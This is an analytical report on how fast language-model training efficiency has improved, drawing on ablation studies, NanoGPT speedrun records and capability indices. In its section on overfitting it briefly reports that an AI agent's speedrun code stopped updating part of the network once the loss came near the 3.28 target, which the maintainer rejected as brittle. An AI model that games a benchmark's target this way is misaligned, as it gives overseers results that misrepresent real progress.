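To see whether the gap between them depends on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to about 20 million, all on the same collection of web text. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these models. For each design, they took the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute C and fitted

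L − 1.9 = A·C^(−a)

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

| Design | A | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The larger exponent means that a transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. This is enough to make its advantage grow without limit, at least in the equation. Suppose a transformer trained with compute C reaches some loss, and an LSTM needs compute C′ to match it. Setting the two losses equal gives

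A_L·C′^(−0.067) = A_T·C^(−0.093)

where A_L and A_T are the LSTM's and the transformer's values of A. Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the gain:

C′/C = (A_L/A_T)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The first factor is constant and the second is C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power of C would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale.

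The measured gap was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The rounded constants in the table give about 7× and 25×. The 29× figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, while the largest LSTM in the experiment used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

Most of the other changes had little effect on the slope. A transformer trained with plain gradient descent scaled about as well as one trained with AdamW, and the retro transformer's exponent (0.089) is close to the modern one's (0.093). Gundlach and colleagues treat these gains as constant, but if the exponents are accurate, the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one would double over seven orders of magnitude.

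### Splitting compute between parameters and text

The other scale-dependent change is the replacement of Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between parameters and text with Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training anything. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law as correct, worked out the loss of a model whose developer follows the 2020 rule, and then asked how little compute would reach the same loss with the best split. Their formula gives these gains:

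| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

Around 10^19 FLOP the two rules give nearly the same split, so the gain disappears. Above that, the 2020 rule produces models that are too large and trained on too little text, and the waste grows with the budget. This may help explain why the mistake lasted two years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

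The calculation uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the gain at 10^22 FLOP is about 2.2× instead of 3.4×.

### Accounting for a gain of 3,360×

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and combined them with the constant gains, which gave a total gain of 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, it is natural to divide the credit among them using logarithms.

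| Change | Gain by 2023 | Natural logarithm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 training rule | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
| 2020 to 2022 training rule | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 0.95 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.12 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for (5.86 + 1.31)/8.12, or 88%, of the total gain in log terms. The remaining 2.6× is about what one would expect from mixtures of experts (2×) and the step from the retro to the modern transformer (1.33×).

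The team found the 352× by dividing the full gap between the LSTM and the retro transformer by the gain from the training rule. A smaller gain from the rule would therefore raise the transformer's share and leave the total unchanged. The 352× can be roughly reproduced from the fitted curves. The formula for the training rule reaches 3.7× at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, presumably the budget assumed for 2023. At that budget, the curves put the retro transformer about 1,400 times ahead of the LSTM, close to 352 × 3.7 = 1,302.

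These figures are from the second version of the paper, dated November 11, 2026. The first version appeared a year earlier, and many discussions of the paper still use its numbers. Gundlach and colleagues also use the first version's total, 6,930×, in their abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference.

| Quantity | First version (November 2025) | Second version (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
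| Gap between LSTM and transformer at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Gap at a loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The share hardly moved, but the total fell by half even though both measured gaps grew slightly. The total depends mostly on the extrapolation.

The new total, 3,360×, is about a seventh of 22,000×, or 81% of it on a logarithmic scale. These shares are a little too high, because Gundlach and colleagues assign the 22,000× to 2012–2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. An eight-month halving time over the full 11 years would give about 93,000×. The new total works out to a gain of about 2.1× a year over those 11 years, compared with 2.8× for the eight-month halving time.

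### Measured progress without new ideas

If a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method the analyst uses for comparison. Suppose a company switches from LSTMs to transformers, which are 100 times as efficient at its current budget. For the next five years it keeps the same methods and quadruples its training compute each year. With the retro transformer's exponent, the gain over an LSTM grows as C^0.33, where C is training compute.

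| Year | Training compute (start = 1) | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over the company's first transformer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100× | 1× |
| 1 | 4 | 158× | 1× |
| 3 | 64 | 392× | 1× |
| 5 | 1,024 | 974× | 1× |

Efficiency improves by 58% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the transformer that the company started with. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year against LSTMs and nothing against ordinary transformers.

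The gain over the LSTM is real in the sense that a company going back to LSTMs in year 5 would need 974 times the compute. But it would be a mistake to treat the 58% as a stream of inventions and expect it to continue if the company stopped expanding its training runs. Ho and colleagues' equation implies that it would continue, while a scale-dependent model predicts that the measured gain would stop growing as soon as compute stopped growing.

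Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the first version's figures to estimate how much efficiency gains depended on growth in compute. Efficiency relative to an LSTM rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. It would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so efficiency would have risen far more slowly after the switch.

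Past gains may also understate future ones. Forethought points out that there could be methods nobody has found yet because they offer little or nothing at today's scale, but which larger budgets would make worthwhile. If so, a long history of modest gains at fixed compute would not rule out a large gain later.

### Other evidence that gains depend on scale

Six months before the first version of the ablation study, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided techniques into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent ones, which help in large runs but have little effect or even do harm in small ones.

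From published results, they estimated gains of 20× to 50× for the transformer, 7× to 11× for mixtures of experts, and 4.8× to 7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. They estimated about 1.7× each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they classed as compute-independent. The largest estimates are also the least controlled. The 11×, for example, comes from comparing the training times of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, which differ in many ways besides their use of experts.

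Sanderson and colleagues also trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one technique at a time to a basic version.

| Technique | Classed as | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (a faster way to run attention on a GPU) | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
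| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They take this as support for their classification, and the compute-dependent techniques did improve with size. But the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The last two figures in the right-hand column are also puzzling, because at 110 million parameters both techniques finished with a lower loss than the basic model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at least 1. The experiment is weak evidence about scale because it used only two sizes, about a factor of two apart, and the runs stopped long before training was complete.

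The combined gain of 3.48× is close to the 3.65× expected if the separate gains multiplied. At the larger size, the combined gain is 1.80× and the product of the separate gains is 1.92×. The large overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found may therefore be specific to the components they combined.

The evidence for mixtures of experts is better. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of about 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20, both growing with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found more than the 2× in the accounting. A reader commenting on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, the research team's announcement of its paper, argues that an ordinary transformer and a mixture of experts need different amounts of text per active parameter, so a comparison that gives both the same amount underestimates the gain. The commenter puts the gain at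 3× to 6×, depending on what fraction of the experts each token uses.

Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to about 11,800×, and even more of it would depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer methods of increasing the number of experts may have this property, but note that these methods came after the period they studied.

### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

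The largest experiments used about 10^17 FLOP for LSTMs, and the 2023 total requires a budget around 10^22 FLOP. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho objects to extrapolating over these five orders of magnitude. He notes that the tendency of gains to grow with scale might change with scale. He also thinks the experiments were small because the study had a limited computing budget.

The team tested how sensitive the total is to the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. Changing that difference by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The statistical intervals on the exponents are much narrower, at most ±0.001, but they hold only if the curves keep the same shape. In every case the team tried, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total.

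Tuning could also bias the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but few have tried to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did adjust the LSTM for large datasets. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried adding a second layer, but that made the model worse. They acknowledge that better settings might still narrow the gap or change the slope. The transformer's exponent also varies between studies. Their value of 0.093 is close to what another team found with the same tokeniser, but Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which used different text and a different tokeniser, imply 0.154.

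Small experiments can underestimate or overestimate how much a technique helps at large scale. A technique that looks useless in a model of 3.6 million parameters might help a large one, so the modest gains found by ablation could be underestimates. But Ho also cites Alex Paino of OpenAI, who worked on GPT-4.5 and reported that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Filtering the training text may be an example, since Forethought describes a study in which its benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was better not to filter.

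### Better text and post-training

The experiments on LSTMs and transformers kept the text fixed, so they can't measure gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured those gains. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy question-answering benchmarks. At the largest budget, going from the 2019 to the 2025 text cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and going from the 2019 recipe (GPT-2) to the 2025 one (OLMo 2) cut it by a factor of 3.7.

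All of these recipes are transformers, so the 3.7× gain over six years fits the finding that methods have improved slowly at small scale since the transformer arrived. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement contributed mostly independently to the benchmark score, but the compute savings don't multiply. The combined gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give 44×.

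Using the 12× to fill the gap between 3,360× and 22,000× would be a mistake, because those totals measure how well models predict text. Better training text may improve exam scores much more than it improves prediction of a fixed set of newspaper or Wikipedia articles. Patel and Han also caution that better text may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from mixed material.

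None of these experiments covers post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute about 10×, though reasoning models cost more to run. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably depends on scale, since a model has to succeed at some tasks before training can reward its successes, but nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Ho argues that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

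### Byrnes on exponential efficiency claims

Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, uses the ablation results to argue against two well-known rates. He calls one of them, the eight-month halving time, "mostly a weird artifact of their methodology", because it counts the growing advantage of an old invention as new progress. He guesses that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the corrected training rule, have brought less than a 10× gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. This figure excludes better data, longer context and post-training, all of which he considers important.

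In the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one reader lists more than a dozen techniques used in recent Chinese models that the ablations did not cover, including an optimiser called Muon that the reader credits with about 2×. One of the ablation paper's authors replies that these fall outside its period, which ends in mid-2023. That defends the paper, but Byrnes's claim about progress up to 2026 still rests partly on guesses. After this and other comments, Byrnes rewrote the post and raised his guess from 3–5× to the present 10×.

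Another commenter doubts that Ho and colleagues' method makes the mistake. Their data include many models from after 2018, at different dates and scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. This is right in principle, but the commenter concedes that date and compute rise together in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Ho and colleagues' own tests, an equation with separate exponents for transformers predicted held-out models a little better than their main one, which slightly favours scale dependence. Ho has since accepted that much of the measured gain could come from scaling up a few old ideas. The word "artifact" still goes too far, because the saving over LSTMs is real at the scale where developers train.

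Byrnes also disputes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. A commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the rate over the whole period. Byrnes answered that Amodei's description of frequent small gains, some medium ones and occasional tenfold ones still implies a total gain of at least 3,000×.

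He suspects double counting. A company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, then buy more chips and drop to 40% because they spend longer waiting for data from each other. If its engineers then get back to 60%, the company could record a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but a forecaster who also counts the new chips at full value would count the same gain twice. This is plausible given the record of large training runs. Figures that a commenter collected for Byrnes's post show utilisation between 30% and 55% from 2019 to 2025, with no steady rise, so by this measure years of engineering work on speed have added less than a factor of two per chip.

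## Sequences of records in speedruns

Ablation experiments test inventions years after people made them. In speedruns, where people compete in public to finish a task as fast as possible, researchers can follow the improvements one record at a time. A forecaster must predict when the next record will come and how much it will improve on the last one.

The simplest model treats each attempt as a random draw from a fixed distribution of results. Under this model, each record is harder to beat than the last, and the wait between records should grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, however, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) found that the waits stayed constant or lengthened slowly, both in video games and in machine-learning benchmarks. They focused on the size of each improvement rather than the waits.

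### A power law for video game records

Speedrunners try to finish a video game in the shortest possible time. Erdil and Sevilla took 25 categories, each a game with a set of rules, from the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com. Every category had at least 50 records, for a total of 1,731. If R_t is the time of the t-th record, their model is

ln(R_t/R_(t+1)) = e^(α + ε) · t^β

The left side is roughly the percentage improvement. α sets the size of the first improvement, β sets how quickly later ones shrink, and ε is random noise. Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes that these come from bell curves shared by all categories, so the estimates for a category with few records also draw on data from the others. When the model is fitted to 50 records per category, α averages −2.48 and β averages −0.93. The typical improvement is 8% after the first record, 1% after the tenth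 and 0.2% after the fiftieth.

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to the first ten records in each category and forecast the size of the 1,481 later improvements. They also adapted it to error rates on machine-learning benchmarks, using data up to November 2021, and forecast the latest improvement on each of 254 benchmarks.

| Forecast | Games: average error | Games: error weighted towards large misses | Benchmarks: average error |
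|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.77% | 3.33% | 16.9% |
| Moving average of past improvements | 0.68% | 3.32% | not tested |
| Improvements shrink exponentially | not tested | not tested | 10.8% |
| Improvements shrink by a power law | 0.59% | 3.20% | 10.6% |

The power law cut the average error by 23% for games and 37% for benchmarks, relative to forecasting no change. When large errors count for more, the gain for games is only 4%, because a few huge improvements caused most of the error and no method predicted them. Forecasting no change is easy to beat in this test, since every new record is an improvement. A fairer test was to forecast the record time eight weeks ahead, by which time there might be no new record. The power law, combined with a model of the waits between records, had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for no change.

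β determines whether the record has a floor. If it is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that the record levels off above zero. For the benchmarks β was about −0.57, which Erdil and Sevilla took as a sign that machine learning was far from its limits. But no benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and such short series don't reliably show whether there is a floor. With only ten records per category, the game data gave a β of −1.30, which (ignoring noise) means that no record could ever fall below 64% of the first one. With 50 records per category, the estimate no longer implied a floor.

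The noise is large enough that a 95% range for the next improvement spans a factor of about 54, and roughly one improvement in 50 should be at least seven times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla left out changes of trend, in which slow progress on a game suddenly speeds up, because their data contained too few to model.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar contest for training a language model. Contestants train a model with 124 million active parameters, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. They train it on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* reproduces the rules from November 2024, which forbid changing the supply of training data, except for the batch size, and allow almost anything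 else. Like the AlexNet measurement, the contest has a fixed target, but it measures time instead of operations.

The starting point was a 45-minute run with code by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

| Date | Record | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1× |
| November 2024 | 7.2 minutes | 6× |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15× |
| March 2026 | 86 seconds | 31× |
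| May 2026 | 81 seconds | 33× |
| October 2026, before the latest record | 39.9 seconds | 68× |
| October 28, 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 403× |

Each record comes with its code, a description and usually a training log, so other people can rerun it. One run proves little because the final loss varies by chance. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record from May that saved 0.6 seconds. The team ran the new version ten times to show that its average loss was below 3.28. The team had also tried about two dozen other ideas, but most made things worse and none appear in the list of records.

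METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, classified the 77 records up to March 2026 by where their ideas came from. Techniques imported from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the 31× speedup, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. One of these inventions, Muon, is a method of adjusting parameters that was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

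The power law for games does not describe this contest well. With a β of −0.93, the typical improvement should have shrunk to about a quarter of its size between the 19th and the 82nd record. In a July study, METR (2026) found that the average percentage improvement stayed steady over that period, with each 1% taking about 16 hours of work. METR doubts that this pattern will hold over a wider range.

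The latest record, described in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), broke the pattern in the other direction, cutting the time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. The method uses the computer's ordinary processors (CPUs), which are otherwise mostly idle, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

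On a logarithmic scale, this jump was about 160 times as large as the median improvement since January 2025, which was about 1.1%. Under Erdil and Sevilla's model, with the amount of noise in the game records, the odds of such a jump would be roughly one in a million. The record before it had already cut the time by 41%, so a change of trend is a better explanation than luck. The jump came partly from using more text. Brunborg's table covers 37 billion tokens, far more than the language model itself trains on.

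### Compute savings of 1.6× a year

Training time can fall because a run needs fewer operations or because the chips perform them faster. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, separated the two by having AI models estimate the training compute of each record from its code and logs. Nearly all the speedup came from fewer operations. Everything else, such as keeping the chips busier or using less precise arithmetic, contributed a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest up to early 2026.

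Gundlach also had an AI model assign each record to one category, such as architecture, optimiser or systems. Architectural changes, such as new activation functions and shortcuts between layers, contributed most. The categories are rough because many records combine several changes.

Gundlach's headline rate, a 1.6-fold saving in compute per year, depends on the choice of dates. The 31× speedup took less than two years of competition, or about 6.5× a year. Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, assuming that the contest started from roughly GPT-2's methods and then caught up with what the field had learned since. This is reasonable given how many early records used imported ideas. The rate also depends on the end date. Gundlach's analysis predates Brunborg's record, a 403× speedup, which over the same seven years would be 2.4× a year in training time.

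The 1.6× is very close to the 1.58× a year that Gundlach interpolated from the ablation experiments for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach calls the match suspicious. The two figures are less comparable than they look, because the 1.58× is an average over 2012 to 2023 that includes the switch to transformers, while every model in the speedrun comparison is a transformer.

For 2019 to 2023, the years that both estimates cover, the ablation results predict a gain of 2.85×, or 1.3× a year, while the speedrun implies 6.77×. The speedrun figure is an average rate compounded over four years, not a measurement of those years, so it would be too high if progress was slower before 2023 than after. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun techniques work only on the speedrun's benchmark, and that the ablation study probably missed some innovations.

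The contest can't show how much software sped up training before 2024, because Karpathy's starting code was already well optimised. METR reports that Gundlach and Whitfill both estimate compute savings of about 1.6× to 1.7× a year since 2019. But Whitfill puts the total speedup on fixed hardware at 707×, while Gundlach puts the total cost reduction at about 75×. If using fewer operations accounts for a factor of about 30 in each total, the remaining factor is 24 in Whitfill's estimate and 2.5 in Gundlach's.

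### GPT-2 for a six-hundredth of the cost

Karpathy's nanochat project provides a check on a larger model. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy wrote that training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 took 32 of Google's TPU chips a week and cost about $43,000. Nanochat beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

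In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Better training data | 8× | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Software optimisation | 2.5× | 14% |
| Total | 600× | 100% |

Only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend, a 30% yearly rise in computation per dollar. Byrnes chose the other figures to be plausible and to multiply to 600.

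An intermediate result helps check some of these guesses. In 2024 Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 for $672, using H100s and FineWeb-Edu, the same educational web text that nanochat uses. The cost has since fallen ninefold, to $73, with similar hardware and data, so the drop came mostly from algorithms and software. Karpathy says that many of the recent improvements originated in the NanoGPT speedrun. Byrnes guesses that algorithms and software together contributed 12.5× over all seven years, which looks about right, or somewhat low.

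That leaves a factor of 64 for 2019 to 2024. Gundlach attributes about 10× to hardware and 3× to using fewer operations, thanks to better text and fewer passes through it, which leaves a little over 2× for software. The 3× is well below Byrnes's 8× for data, and Gundlach thinks that even some of the 3× came from using text better. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, so a larger dataset of the same quality would also have helped. These factors are all uncertain, since the number of passes is a guess and the prices could be off by a factor of four. The two projects also used different tests to decide when they had matched GPT-2.

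### Overfitting, scale and the floor

A contest with one target rewards tricks that work only for that target. METR had AI agents try to improve the March 2026 record, and one agent's code stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. The contest's maintainer rejected this as brittle. The maintainer judged that only about 50% and 60% of the two best agents' speedups came from changes worth keeping.

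The fixed target can also keep useful ideas from setting records. djdumpling's team tested several new optimisers that need more than 1,500 training steps to warm up, but a record run at the time lasted only about 1,450. These optimisers might still improve longer training runs.

Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, accepts that some of its methods are unlikely to work in large models. The best evidence that others do comes from a test reported in BlinkDL's copy of the project notes. The October 2024 recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, a 2.5-fold saving. On the small model, the same month's recipe was about 3.5 times as fast as the starting point, so most of the gain carried over to a model twelve times larger. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger still. Brunborg's hints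 may carry over less well, because a small model that trains for seconds can memorise few rare phrases and so benefits more from a lookup table of them.

The speedrun could also understate progress, because it keeps the size of the model nearly constant and so misses scale-dependent gains.

Training time must have a minimum, but the record has been a poor guide to it. The record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, after contestants had applied a long list of optimisations, and then fell by 20% in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. It has since fallen by another factor of about 20. At 6.7 seconds, fixed overheads such as loading data take a larger share of the time, and reducing them reveals little about how efficiently models learn. Gundlach recommends tracking operations and training tokens instead. Even those measures could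 miss some of the computation behind the latest record, because its CPUs process billions of tokens that the model never trains on.

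## Efficiency estimates from capability indices

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training efficiency improved roughly 3× a year, based on how well models up to 2023 predict newspaper and Wikipedia text. Predicting such text is no longer a good measure of what developers are trying to improve, because post-training teaches models to answer questions, write code and reason through problems, which doesn't necessarily make them better at it. Newer estimates therefore use benchmark scores.

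Benchmarks stop measuring progress once models reach the top scores, which Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says tends to happen within one to three years. A benchmark can also be too hard to distinguish weaker models. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, so neither benchmark can track progress all the way from GPT-2 to o3.

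### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Most models take several benchmarks, and these overlaps reveal how hard one benchmark is compared with another. The equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. The function σ, also used in the ImageNet equation, turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

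The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The team therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so their expected scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute.

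The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Leaving out random sets of benchmarks hardly changed this rate. A single ability score hides some specialisation. Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken. The team also checked whether developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Models' estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on those benchmarks than on others, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference could be due to chance.

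Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the paper's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now combines 41 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Both versions of the scale show faster progress from April 2024. The yearly rise went from 0.35 to 0.69 units in the paper, and from about 8 to 15 ECI points in Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

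### From ability to efficiency

To get from ability to efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C_m = k·ln F_m + b

Here k is how much a model's ability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The team estimated k from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, so compute varies within a family while b stays fixed. This addresses part of Whitfill's objection to the 2024 study.

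Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. The team used this value to calculate b for every other model. Among models that set ability records, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much compute, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell about 6× a year.

The result is very sensitive to k. If the best models gain G units of ability a year while their training compute grows by a factor g, then

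yearly efficiency gain = e^(G/k)/g

With G = 0.55 and compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a k of 0.168 gives a yearly efficiency gain of 5.9×. The Llama 2 value of 0.20 gives 3.5×, and the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 gives 22×. The estimate rises as k falls because a lower k means that compute adds less ability, so better methods and data must explain more of the progress. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed so much from the older families. They were suspicious of its result but saw no strong reason to leave it out.

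They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, models with record ability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| k from Llama families, models with record b | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models together, models with record ability | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Ordinary regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Direct observation | 10× | 2× to 400× |

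The 2.7× estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line through all of them means attributing some of the gain from methods to compute.

Ordinary regression adds the release date to the equation and estimates both effects at once. It gives a rise in ability of 0.37 units a year at fixed compute, which together with the 20× estimate implies a k of only about 0.12. But compute and release date rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Errors in the compute figures would also tend to lower k and raise the efficiency estimate.

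Direct observation uses the fixed-target method with a narrow band of ability as the target, and needs no k. The median across the ten bands was 10×, but two of them gave 300× and 400×. Small samples can produce absurd rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

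Estimates from more recent data are also sensitive to k. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared and that the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a k of about 6.5 ECI points, which would make the efficiency gain e^(14/6.5)/5, or about 1.7× a year. One unit on the paper's scale is worth roughly 22 ECI points, judging by the two estimates of the 2024 acceleration, so the Llama average for k is about 3.7 ECI points. Using that k instead, the same calculation gives a gain of about 9× a year.

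### Scher's frontier of least compute

In December 2025 Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied mainly on direct observation. Scher measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and took most of the compute figures from Epoch AI. For each target score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher drew a trend line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model.

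| Score reached | Models on the line | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median is 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also took a weighted average of the logarithms, giving more weight to scores with more data and none to the last three rows. This came to 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

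The higher figure depends heavily on one row, the score of 45. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25×, while the median would stay close to 16×. Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45, in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because xAI used a great deal of compute for that score, not because training became ten times as efficient in a week.

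Without Grok 3, the rate in that row is still more than 3,000× a year, partly because all the models in it came out within seven months. When a reader attributed the headline result to Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, Scher dropped both, and the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. Scher left Grok 4 out of the main analysis because its compute estimate is uncertain. Including it produces rates in the billions for some of the highest scores.

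Because the method picks out the model with the least compute, it is also skewed by underestimates of compute, which can set the trend, while overestimates usually drop out. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× because of a few wrong entries in the database. Developers of later models have also had more chance to train for the benchmarks in the index, some of which didn't exist when the earlier models came out.

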